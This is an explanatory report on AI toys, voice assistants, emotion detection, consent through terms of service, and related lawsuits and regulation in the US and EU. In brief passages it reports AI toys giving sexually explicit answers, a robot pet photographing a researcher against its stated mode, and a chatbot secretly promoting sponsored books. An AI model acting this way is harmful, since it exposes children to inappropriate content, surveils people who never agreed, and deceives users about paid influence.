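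Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports on PIRG's tests of seven toys. Kumma, a teddy bear that had discussed sex at length in 2025, now cut such conversations off, but two other toys gave sexually explicit answers. Curio's Grok, a toy rocket, and Ropet's Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Kamomo also unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in a mode that its maker says prevents this.

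On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed that they were safe. They had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's US site, including some that sellers said could track a child's emotional growth. Amazon replied that its sellers must obey the law. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that ten days later Amazon removed many of the toys and announced strict safety checks for the rest.

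### What an attentive assistant could do for people

The same abilities can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. An assistant that ignores a user's obvious distress is unlikely to have that effect. Flourish had no recorded manipulative farewells, which suggests that a companion can be warm and still let people leave.

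Children may benefit too. PIRG criticizes the toys but accepts that chatbots could give children personal support with learning. The National (2025) reports that PIRG cites research in which chatbots improved children's language and literacy. Common Sense Media found that the toys could spark curiosity and make up stories based on a child's interests, though not reliably.

One argument for detecting emotion is safety, since people in trouble often don't say so. An assistant that noticed fear in a caller's voice could have a member of staff check a bank transfer, as some assistants did in the simulated calls described earlier after researchers told them to. A false alarm here has different consequences from a wasted advertisement, and they depend on how the assistant responds. Most people wrongly flagged by the hypothetical detector won't mind much if the assistant asks "Are you all right?",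 but the same error rate is intolerable if the assistant calls an ambulance.

Real products respond inconsistently even when the words alone signal danger. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, Bondu responded well to a series of statements about self-harm and alerted the parent. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and sent no alert.

The case for emotion detection as an accessibility tool rests more on what the technology could do than on results. An assistant that detected confusion could slow down or repeat itself for someone with memory problems. A person who finds tone of voice hard to read could ask how a remark had sounded, which Amazon's Halo wristband offered to tell its wearers. But Common Sense Media notes that voice software performs differently across accents, dialects and speech that is still developing. It may therefore work worst for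 some of the people who could benefit most.

Helping someone in these ways may also take less data than selling to them. An assistant can slow down for a confused person without keeping a record of the confusion after the conversation ends. A company has to keep a record of a woman's moods if it wants to save a pillow offer for the evenings when she usually feels low.

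## Does accepting the terms of service amount to consent?

A company needs a legal justification to keep a record of a woman's moods, or even of her questions about pillows. It will often cite consent, and its evidence is usually that somebody accepted the terms of service while setting up the device.

Accepting the terms of service is valid consent only if the person knows what will happen to their data and agrees to that particular use, not just to using the product. They must also be able to refuse without losing something they reasonably need, and to change their mind later. European data protection law comes close to this standard, but American law often requires less.

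A new Alexa owner sees a welcome screen with a notice that Amazon processes and keeps audio in the cloud to provide and improve its services. The screen links to the terms and the privacy notice, and the owner must accept the terms to register the device. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described this process in *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over accidental recordings.

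### What people know when they click

Hardly anyone reads terms of service. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Of these, 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone had to open the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency, and 98% of participants missed these clauses.

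A second experiment is more relevant to microphones at home. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) tested 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the privacy policy allowed NameDrop to switch on the camera or microphone of any device people used to reach the service, at any time and without further notice. Of the participants, 91.4% accepted the policy, most without opening it. When the researchers later asked about concerns, only one person mentioned the clause.

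Of the 112 people who opened the policy, 43 rejected it. They may simply have been more cautious than the others, since readers spent an average of 70 seconds on a text that takes at least 26 minutes to read. Participants also believed they were reviewing a website before its launch, and might have taken more care over a microphone in their own kitchen. Those who didn't mention a clause may still have noticed it. Still, the results make it hard to treat a click as evidence that someone knew what a policy contained.

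People can learn how a device works without reading its terms, so researchers have also asked smart speaker owners what they know. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 users and 17 people who had decided against buying a speaker. The users had few privacy concerns, but some of their reasons were poor. They thought companies wouldn't find them interesting enough to bother with, or that no company could store so much audio.

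*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. At the time, both companies kept recordings indefinitely by default. About 48% of the owners knew this, 41% thought the companies kept recordings only temporarily, and the rest thought they kept nothing or weren't sure. The owners controlled the devices and were recruited from an online work site whose members probably know more about technology than most people. Others in their homes may well have known less.

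These studies are old, and nobody seems to have asked owners of Alexa+ or Gemini for Home the same knowledge questions. Both assistants have longer memories, and Alexa+ also includes advertisements in conversations, so owners now have more to know.

### One click for many uses

Malkin and colleagues also showed why consent has to be specific. They used a browser extension to play each owner up to five of their own stored recordings, chosen at random, and asked how acceptable various uses of each would be.

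| Use of the recording | Share of recordings for which owners found it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Quality control by a computer | 15.3% |
| Quality control by an employee | 31.3% |
| Promotional offers from Amazon or Google | 48.7% |
| Features provided by other companies | 49.7% |
| Promotional offers from other companies | 64.6% |

These owners gave largely the same answers when the researchers asked about using only a transcript, so deleting the audio would not have removed most of their objections to advertising.

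About 72% of the owners had never had a privacy concern about their speaker, and 55% didn't want to delete any of the recordings they heard. Many would probably have agreed to storage and quality control if asked. But a single "accept" button gives them no way to agree to help Alexa understand accents while refusing the advertising they dislike.

European regulators distinguish accepting terms of service from giving consent. The main guidance is *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The guidelines are not law, but they set out how those authorities interpret it.

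Under the e-Privacy Directive, a company needs consent to store or read information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested. Under the GDPR, the company also needs a legal basis, such as consent or carrying out a contract, for what it then does with personal data.

If a registered user asks for the weather, the assistant can process the question without separate consent, because the user requested the answer and has a contract for the service. The EDPB warns against confusing that contract with consent under the GDPR. Agreeing to a contract makes it valid, but doesn't by itself authorise every use of data it describes.

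Building an advertising profile from the same question does require consent, because users never explicitly request advertising. The EDPB wants a separate opt-in for each purpose that depends on consent. It also says companies generally can't rely on the contract as grounds for using recordings to improve an assistant, since the assistant already works out of the box.

EuroCommerce (2021), which represents retailers, objected to the draft guidelines, arguing that companies could rely on a contract or on their "legitimate interest", another legal basis in the GDPR, and that profiling is only a means to an end such as marketing. EuroCommerce is right that the GDPR doesn't always require consent, but its argument is weaker for voice assistants because the e-Privacy rule on reading data from a device has no exception for legitimate interests. The final guidelines allow a contract to cover personalisation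 that is strictly necessary for a service the user requested, but still give profiling as an example of a use that needs consent.

Conversational shopping makes this distinction harder to draw. If a woman asks an assistant to remember that she sleeps badly and suggest bedding, personalisation is arguably the service she wants. If a manufacturer pays for its pillow to appear in the answer, that part is advertising. In less obvious cases, the EDPB considers how the company promotes the service, what an average user expects and whether the service could work without personalisation.

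A voice sample can reveal how stressed a speaker is, but the speaker can't tell whether a company is analysing it for stress. In its guidelines, the EDPB therefore wants companies to disclose which aspects of a recording they process. On this view, someone who agrees to have their speech transcribed has not also agreed to have their mood assessed.

### Refusing, and changing one's mind

A buyer who dislikes Amazon's terms can return the speaker and use simpler devices, such as a kitchen timer. That is a real choice, and a better one than people have with a bank or an employer. The choice gets worse once the customer has paid for the device and built routines around it. When Amazon ended local processing on the Echo, for example, the affected customers had to accept cloud processing or stop using voice commands on a speaker they already owned.

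Some people accept such terms reluctantly. Lau and colleagues found that users trusted the companies mainly because they couldn't use the speakers otherwise, and that some were resigned to losing privacy. A press release from BI Norwegian Business School describes a survey in which 72% of respondents never switched their smart speaker off during sensitive conversations. The researchers call this "privacy cynicism". But respondents may also have trusted the speaker or forgotten it was there, so we can infer little about consent from a microphone left on.

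Bundled accounts make refusal even harder, because a customer may have to give up the whole account to refuse one use of voice data. The EDPB gives the example of an assistant whose users must accept a 30-page privacy policy that also covers e-mail, cloud storage and social media. It concludes that such a policy would break the GDPR's transparency rules.

Withdrawing consent requires finding the right control. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, 56% of owners didn't know they could review their recordings. Of those who knew, 45% didn't know they could also delete them. The controls have changed since 2019, but turning off the voice recording history was still the hardest task in the 2026 Canadian study described earlier.

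Even people who successfully withdraw consent can't fully take back what they have said. Under the European guidelines, a company must stop training new models on the person's data and delete the data unless it has another valid reason to keep it. It doesn't have to delete models it has already trained, though it should reduce the risk that they leak personal information. This is a reasonable compromise, since retraining a large model for every customer who changes their mind would be impractical.

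### People who never accepted anything

Treating acceptance of the terms as consent assumes that the person speaking is the one who accepted them. The owner was the main speaker in only 53.5% of the recordings in the sample that Malkin and colleagues studied. Another member of the household was speaking in 32.4% and a guest in 4.3%. The owners attributed at least 6.75% of the recordings to children. One parent wrote, "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording."

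The EDPB says companies must inform everyone whose data they process, including guests and people a device records by mistake, but concedes that this could be especially difficult in practice. A speaker can't easily read a privacy notice to each visitor. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company should therefore use the data of someone without an account only to carry out that person's request, since it can't attribute consent to them. If a guest asks about back pain, the assistant can answer, but the company shouldn't add back pain to anyone's advertising profile.

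To recognise one person's voice, an assistant may have to compare it with the voices of everyone else in the room, including people who never agreed to biometric analysis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) proposes that the assistant identify a speaker only when that person starts the process, for example by saying "identification".

When a company relies on consent, European law requires a parent's permission for a child under 16, or under a lower age in some countries. The parents who own the speaker can give that permission for their own child, but not for a visiting friend.

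A cleaner or carer may know exactly what a smart speaker does and still have little choice. A dinner guest who dislikes the device can ask the host to unplug it or go home early. A live-in nanny who makes the same request has to consider how her employer will react, so her silence is weak evidence that she agrees.

### When one person can consent for another

American wiretap law often depends on how many people in a conversation have agreed to the recording. Under the federal rule, known as one-party consent, recording is generally legal if the person doing it takes part in the conversation or if any participant has agreed beforehand. The exception is a recording made to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Some states, including Washington, Florida and Maryland, generally require the consent of everyone in a private conversation, a rule known as all-party consent.

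The table shows how these rules apply to a home where the husband registered the speaker, assuming that accepting the terms counts as his consent to recording.

| What happens | One-party consent | All-party consent |
|---|---|---|
| The wife asks Alexa a question | Amazon takes part in the exchange | Her deliberate use may imply consent |
| The speaker accidentally records the couple talking | The husband's consent might be enough | The wife must consent too |
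| The speaker accidentally records the wife and a nanny | Neither has consented | Neither has consented |
| The husband records breakfast with a Bee | The husband's consent is probably enough | The wife must consent too |

The third case is the hardest for a company to defend with terms of service, because nobody in the conversation accepted them. The situation is common, since the person who set up a kitchen speaker is often not in the room when others talk near it.

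### What the judge decided in Garner v. Amazon

Kaeli Garner and other Alexa users tested some of these rules when they sued Amazon in 2021. They allege that Amazon secretly recorded conversations not meant for Alexa, let people listen to the recordings and stored them indefinitely, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a summary by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of their law firms.

Registered Alexa users lost their wiretap claims against Amazon because Judge Robert Lasnik found they had consented in advance to the recording, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). In July 2025 he let them bring a nationwide class action under Washington's consumer protection law. He refused to let non-registrants sue as a class under state wiretap laws because, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit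 against Amazon* (2025), they had offered no method for working out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person.

On 31 March 2026 the judge dismissed the named registrants' consumer protection claim as well. They had to show that Amazon did something likely to deceive a substantial part of the public, and that this injured them. He found no deception about the existence of accidental recordings, because Amazon had disclosed them during registration. He reasoned that anyone who read how these recordings happen would expect daily errors in a home where someone is called Alexa or owns a Lexus.

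The registrants also complained that Amazon hadn't disclosed how often these errors occur. They cited evidence of one to three per device per month, lower than the estimates from laboratory tests of older speakers. The judge put the rate at about 1% of recordings, whereas owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey thought over 10% of theirs were unintentional. A company can count only the errors it recognises, which may explain part of the gap. The judge found no false statement to customers, because Amazon had called the errors "exceedingly rare" internally but had declined to call them "very rare" in public.

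The judge based his reasoning on disclosure partly on *Gray v. Amazon*, an earlier case about using Alexa data for advertising. The court in that case held that a practice isn't unfair or deceptive if a company's policies allow for it rather than conceal it. Amazon won even though its Alexa privacy pages had once omitted the advertising use.

Part of the registrants' claim failed for a different reason. The judge assumed that Amazon had misled customers for a time about what it did with accidental recordings, and had broken its promises about deletion. But it was undisputed that no human reviewer had heard the plaintiffs' accidental recordings, and none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete anything. They also gave no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading, so those statements could not have caused their losses.

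In 2022, the registrants' acceptance of the terms counted as consent, even though they hadn't read them. In 2026, they couldn't show that Amazon's statements had misled them, because they hadn't read those statements. Both outcomes follow ordinary legal reasoning, but together they leave a typical customer, who accepts terms without reading them, with little protection.

People who hadn't registered an account did better in court than those who had. Amazon argued that its terms bound everyone who used Alexa on a registered account. The judge disagreed, because someone can use a device that another person bought without knowing about or relying on the buyer's contract.

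He did accept that one spouse can sometimes agree for the other. Michael McNealy had bought an Alexa device with his wife and let her register it for them both, so her acceptance bound him and he lost his claim. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up their device, and Amazon couldn't show that she had authorised him to accept anything for her. In the breakfast example, the outcome might depend on whether the couple chose the speaker together.

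The judge also distinguished deliberate commands from accidental recordings. Someone who deliberately speaks to Alexa implicitly consents to a recording, because the device needs one to work. A remark to a husband involves no technology until the device activates by mistake. Tesoriero had created a voice profile and knew that Alexa responded to its wake word, but this didn't prove she knew that it could record her other conversations.

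Once the plaintiff had sued Amazon over accidental recordings, however, she clearly knew about them, and the judge held that she had implicitly consented to any later ones by continuing to live with the device and use it. This reasoning gives far more weight to knowledge than to choice. A person who learns of such recordings and sues can end up with less protection than one who never finds out. The plaintiff could presumably have unplugged the device, but a child or a live-in carer might not be free to do that.

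Three people can pursue claims over accidental recordings. Tesoriero's claim under Washington law covers only recordings from before the lawsuit, and a court would have to examine each one because some may be too short or unclear to count as a conversation. Ricky Babani in Florida and Caron Watkins in Maryland can continue partly because Amazon hadn't separately analysed their states' laws. All three also have federal claims, in which a jury or judge must decide whether the recordings were "intentional", given that Amazon knew they would sometimes happen. Amazon hasn't yet defeated the claims, but this doesn't mean that it broke the law.

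The registrants asked the judge in April to restore their class claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about disclosure. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, the latest development listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

### Telling people is not the same as asking them

Six days after Amazon filed that opposition, the FTC took a stricter view of consent in the Active Listening case, rejecting the claim by Cox and its partners that people had opted in by accepting their apps' terms. The FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms is not "opt-in consent" for such an invasive service, or for using voice data from inside people's homes. The settlements bar the three firms from misrepresenting whether consumers have agreed to the use of their voice data.

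Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that more invasive data collection requires more specific and conspicuous consent. That is a sensible reading, but the case is a limited precedent because the firms settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's view of consent, and because the service never collected voice data.

The FTC's position is compatible with the dismissal of the registrants' consumer protection claim because deception and consent are different questions. A deception claim depends on what a reasonable customer would have understood from the information available, while consent depends on whether a particular person agreed to a particular use. The judge drew this distinction in a footnote, writing that the issue was not "affirmative consent" but whether the practice could deceive the public.

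Amazon's disclosures can defeat the husband's claim that it misled him about accidental recordings and still be no evidence that his wife agreed to them. Similarly, if a clothes shop put up a clear sign saying that it films its changing rooms, a customer would struggle to prove that the shop had hidden the cameras, but the sign wouldn't show that everyone who tried on a shirt had agreed to be filmed.

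The 2022 ruling is harder to reconcile with the FTC's view because the judge treated accepting the terms as consent to recording. But the two cases involve different laws and very different conduct. Amazon's customers had bought a device that responds to speech and sometimes makes mistakes, whereas Cox advertised deliberate eavesdropping on private conversations. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so a fully disclosed practice can still be illegal.

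Many planned or possible uses of household speech fall between these cases. An assistant that remembers a question about insomnia and later recommends a pillow is doing more than answering a request, but less than eavesdropping on a family's conversation. Courts will probably have to draw the line for newer products too. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs are bringing wiretap claims against AI voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants. A company could avoid much of the uncertainty by asking permission separately before each new use of someone's speech and respecting a refusal.

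## What have regulators and courts done?

Different laws apply to recording a conversation, keeping the recording, recognising the speaker and judging their mood. So far, companies have had to pay mostly for making and keeping recordings. No regulator or court seems to have penalised a company for using household speech to persuade somebody.

### Accidental recordings

Apple and Google have settled class actions over accidental activations of their voice assistants, while denying that they broke the law. In the Apple case, users alleged that Siri recorded private conversations when nobody had said "Hey, Siri" or pressed a button. Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025) reports that they also complained that people had reviewed the recordings. They sued mainly under federal and California laws against recording people without consent.

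Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit by Siri users. The court gave final approval on 16 October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the users' law firms. Payments began in January 2026. iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* reports payments of about $8.02 per device, for up to five devices.

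Apple also had to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and publish a page about its "Improve Siri" option, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Customers who choose that option let Apple keep and review their recordings. Apple had introduced the option in 2019, so the settlement dealt with old recordings more than it changed how Siri works.

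The $95 million Apple paid to settle claims over Siri recordings equals about nine hours of its 2024 profit of roughly $94 billion, not the two days stated in Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*. The users' lawyers had estimated that Apple might owe as much as $1.5 billion if it lost at trial.

A federal judge approved Google's $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. The plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant devices recorded people who hadn't said "Hey Google", sometimes in response to sounds such as breaking glass, and that Google sent recordings to outside contractors without permission. Their claims included breach of contract and violations of the federal Wiretap Act and California's all-party consent law.

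About 1.49 million people filed claims in Google's settlement. Buyers of Google's devices should get roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10. The lawyers get about $22.7 million. When the judge approved the settlement, payments still had to wait for the court to enter a formal judgment. Unlike Apple's settlement, Google's seems to be only about money.

The privacy group includes members of a user's household whose speech a device recorded by accident, according to PPC Land's *Google seeks approval for $68 million voice assistant privacy settlement*. The woman at breakfast could therefore have claimed a few dollars from Google without accepting its terms. In *Garner*, by contrast, the judge refused to let non-registrants sue Amazon as a class. But the court in the Google case had also refused to certify a privacy class before the parties settled. That weakened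 the privacy group's position and probably helps explain why its members got less than people who bought a speaker.

Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users also accused Google of using accidental recordings to target advertisements. The settlement leaves that accusation untested. Apple has said it never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. The persona experiments, which found no labels from Siri, are consistent with that statement.

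European authorities have mostly investigated companies' use of people to review recordings. In 2019, after a contractor leaked Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, Hamburg's data protection authority began proceedings to stop Google's reviewers from listening to users' recordings. Google agreed to suspend the reviews across the EU for at least three months. This result came much faster than those of the American lawsuits, but nobody received compensation. In October 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation into Siri recordings after a complaint by France's Human Rights League. Opening an investigation does not establish that Apple broke the law.

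### Children's voices and promises to delete

The main American case about keeping recordings concerns children. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the FTC under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law that protects children under 13. According to the department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. COPPA allows a company to keep them only as long as it reasonably needs them. The government also alleged that Amazon told customers they could delete recordings, transcripts and location data, then sometimes failed to delete everything they had asked it to.

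The Sun Journal reports that, according to the lawsuit, more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon responded that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching its children's service, and that parents could choose whether and how long it kept recordings. Amazon settled for $25 million.

The court order matters more than the penalty because it limits what Amazon can do with the data. Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and the FTC says it may not use them to train its algorithms. Amazon also may not use voice or location data to create or improve any product after a customer of any age asks for its deletion, according to FTC guidance on the case. The company also had to tell users about the lawsuit and set up a privacy programme for location data.

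A regulator can win this kind of case more easily than a customer can. The plaintiffs in *Garner* had to show that Amazon's conduct had injured them personally, but the FTC did not need to identify a specific child harmed by the practice.

IAPP's *FTC, DOJ order $30.8M fine, corrective measures against Amazon's Alexa, Ring* describes a parallel case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The FTC alleged that, without customers' consent, employees had access to customers' videos and Ring used videos to train algorithms. Ring settled for $5.8 million.

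The FTC has since tightened its COPPA rules, which now count voiceprints as personal information and expressly forbid companies to keep children's data indefinitely. Companies had until April 2026 to comply. A toymaker that records a six-year-old must follow these rules, but they don't protect the child's parents.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's unusually strict Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to get a person's informed, written consent before collecting their voiceprint (Top Class Actions, 2025). Even with consent, the company may not sell the voiceprint or otherwise profit from it.

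Alexa users argue that Amazon broke this law when it created their voice IDs. In November 2025 a federal judge certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since 27 June 2014, according to the ruling reproduced in *Amazon Alexa class action certification* (2025). Amazon admitted that about 1.18 million Alexa users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled in Voice ID between October 2017 and June 2023. It denies that the feature unlawfully collects or uses biometric identifiers, according to Open Class Actions' *Amazon Alexa Voice ID Biometric Open Class Action Certified in Illinois Settlement*. Despite that title, the judge did not approve a settlement.

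BIPA sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) puts them at $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. With one violation per person, Amazon could owe 1.18 million people between about $1.2 billion and $5.9 billion. That is many times what Apple paid and gives Amazon a strong reason to contest or settle the case. So far the judge has decided only that the users can sue together, and Amazon has not had to pay or change anything.

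A March 2026 appeals court ruling in another BIPA case makes it harder for Amazon to break up the class in this one. The court upheld a class of people whose faces Amazon had allegedly captured when they tried on products virtually, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026). Amazon said it would ask the Supreme Court to review that decision, Mealey's reported in *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (2026).

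New voice claims include *Rogers v. Amazon*, filed in May 2026. The complaint alleges that Amazon's cloud business uses the word "voiceprint" in its own documentation and requires business customers to comply with BIPA. If this is true, Amazon will struggle to argue that it didn't know the law applied to voices.

BIPA covers biometric data that can identify a person, so it probably wouldn't apply to software that estimated an unidentified speaker was sad without creating anything that could be used to recognise her again.

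### Televisions

The first big American case on automatic content recognition came in 2017, when the FTC and New Jersey accused the television maker Vizio of unfair and deceptive practices. Vizio had collected second-by-second viewing data from 11 million sets without properly telling their owners, and had added the recognition software to some older sets through remote updates, according to InternetUA's *Смарт-телевізори стежать за тим, що ви дивитеся* (2026). Before selling the data, Vizio attached sex, age, income, marital status, household size, education and home value, according to Rijo's *ACR* (2026). Vizio paid $2.2 million, about 20 cents per television, and had to get clear consent from then on.

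Eight years later, on 15 December 2025, Texas sued five other makers (Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL) over similar accusations, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). The state relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. State AG Report's *Texas AG Strikes Samsung Deal over Smart TV Data Collection* says the state accused Samsung of using unclear notices during setup to steer people into content recognition, then spreading the steps for opting out across several menus.

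The early rulings were mixed. Within two days, a judge temporarily barred Hisense from collecting Texans' viewing data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Smart TV Firm Blocked From Tracking Users in Texas Case* (2025). Other judges refused to issue such orders against LG and TCL, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton's Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Defeats Texas' Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026) reports that the judge in Samsung's case granted an order, withdrew it after realising he had already scheduled a hearing, and then denied Texas's request.

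Texas dropped its claims against LG that December. But in May 2026 LG accepted a court judgment requiring it to get Texans' consent before collecting their viewing data, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026). National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) lists a pop-up notice and a simple way to opt out among the changes.

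Samsung agreed to add similar disclosures and consent screens. The company maintains that its earlier notices followed state rules and that its televisions "do not spy on consumers", according to Fox 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*. Neither settlement bans content recognition, so both companies can keep using it if viewers click "agree". The cases against Hisense, Sony and TCL were still open in July 2026.

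Nebraska sued TCL on 25 November 2026 under two state consumer protection laws. KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026) reports the state's allegation that TCL televisions save viewing data while offline and send it once they reconnect. The state also says the data "may be used" to profile people by religion, politics or health, which is a claim about possible rather than actual use. Like Texas, Nebraska combines privacy claims with concerns about China, so a court may have to separate two different arguments.

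Viewers who sue television makers have had less success. A federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims in a proposed class action against Sony, leaving two common-law claims, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*.

In Portugal, a consumer association has asked the courts to examine LG's televisions. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* reports that the association is concerned partly because the sets appeared to store audio while offline in tests. LG denies spying on its customers.

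A consent screen is useful only if opting out works. Samsung, LG and Amazon say that content recognition is off by default, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026). The article also cites Northeastern University measurements in which Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets still sent traffic consistent with content recognition after researchers had opted out. In the 2024 British and Californian tests, such traffic stopped completely after researchers opted out. The newer traffic was encrypted, so it doesn't prove that any company ignored an opt-out, but it gives regulators a reason to test televisions as well as read the companies' notices.

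### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

None of these American cases depended on whether a company had inferred someone's feelings. The EU's AI Act directly covers such inferences, but part of it doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, amended the Act and delayed some of its rules, mainly because technical standards were late.

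| Rule in the AI Act | Does it cover homes? | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | Not for family life | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Yes, when an organisation uses it | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for other emotion recognition | Yes | No, from 2 December 2027 |

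The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. Its introductory text excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The rules therefore probably apply to software that judges from the woman's voice at breakfast that she is sad, but may not apply if it judges only that she is tired. They probably don't apply to software that infers her mood from a transcript, as Bee presumably does for its owners, because text isn't biometric data.

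Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover family homes, but a home is also a workplace for a live-in nanny, so a device that inferred her mood for her employer might well be illegal.

Other emotion recognition is classed as high-risk, which brings duties to manage risks, keep technical records, test accuracy and allow human oversight. These would be useful for home devices because the accuracy of voice software varies so much between speakers. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the date for stand-alone systems is now 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, a company can sell mood detection for European homes without meeting these duties.

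Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to recognise people's emotions must tell them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) assign this duty to the "deployer", the organisation that decides to use a system and for what purpose. Deployers must clearly inform everyone exposed to the system, no later than the first exposure. If Amazon analysed emotion in European kitchens to choose advertisements, it would presumably have to tell not only the man who registered the speaker but also his wife and their dinner guests. But someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer, so a husband who ran a mood-detecting app on his wife would have no duty under the Act to tell her.

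A company that tells people it uses emotion recognition still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. National authorities gained their enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority.

The Act also requires the makers of virtual assistants and AI companions to design them so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Most people know that Alexa isn't human. They are less likely to know whether a company has paid for its answer, and this part of the Act doesn't require companies to disclose this.

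### How harmful must manipulation be?

The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, but the threshold of harm is the same. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

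The last condition excludes many deceptive sales tactics. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books, and it was effective. But the only harm was that readers got a free novel they might not otherwise have picked, so the ban would almost certainly not apply. It also would not apply if an assistant used the same tactics to sell an overpriced pillow. It might apply if the assistant persuaded a confused pensioner to take out a ruinous loan.

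The Act's introductory text adds that ordinary, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A high threshold for harm is reasonable, because a ban on every message that changed someone's mind would cover most advertising and a fair amount of public health advice. But it also benefits sellers who profit from many small purchases. European consumer law fills some of this gap by prohibiting misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm.

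### Companion chatbots

American states have begun to regulate chatbots that act as friends or partners, mainly because of fears about suicide. Under a New York law in force since November 2025, companies must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also remind users, at least every three hours of continuous use, that they aren't talking to a person.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It has similar rules on suicide and adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including reminders to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

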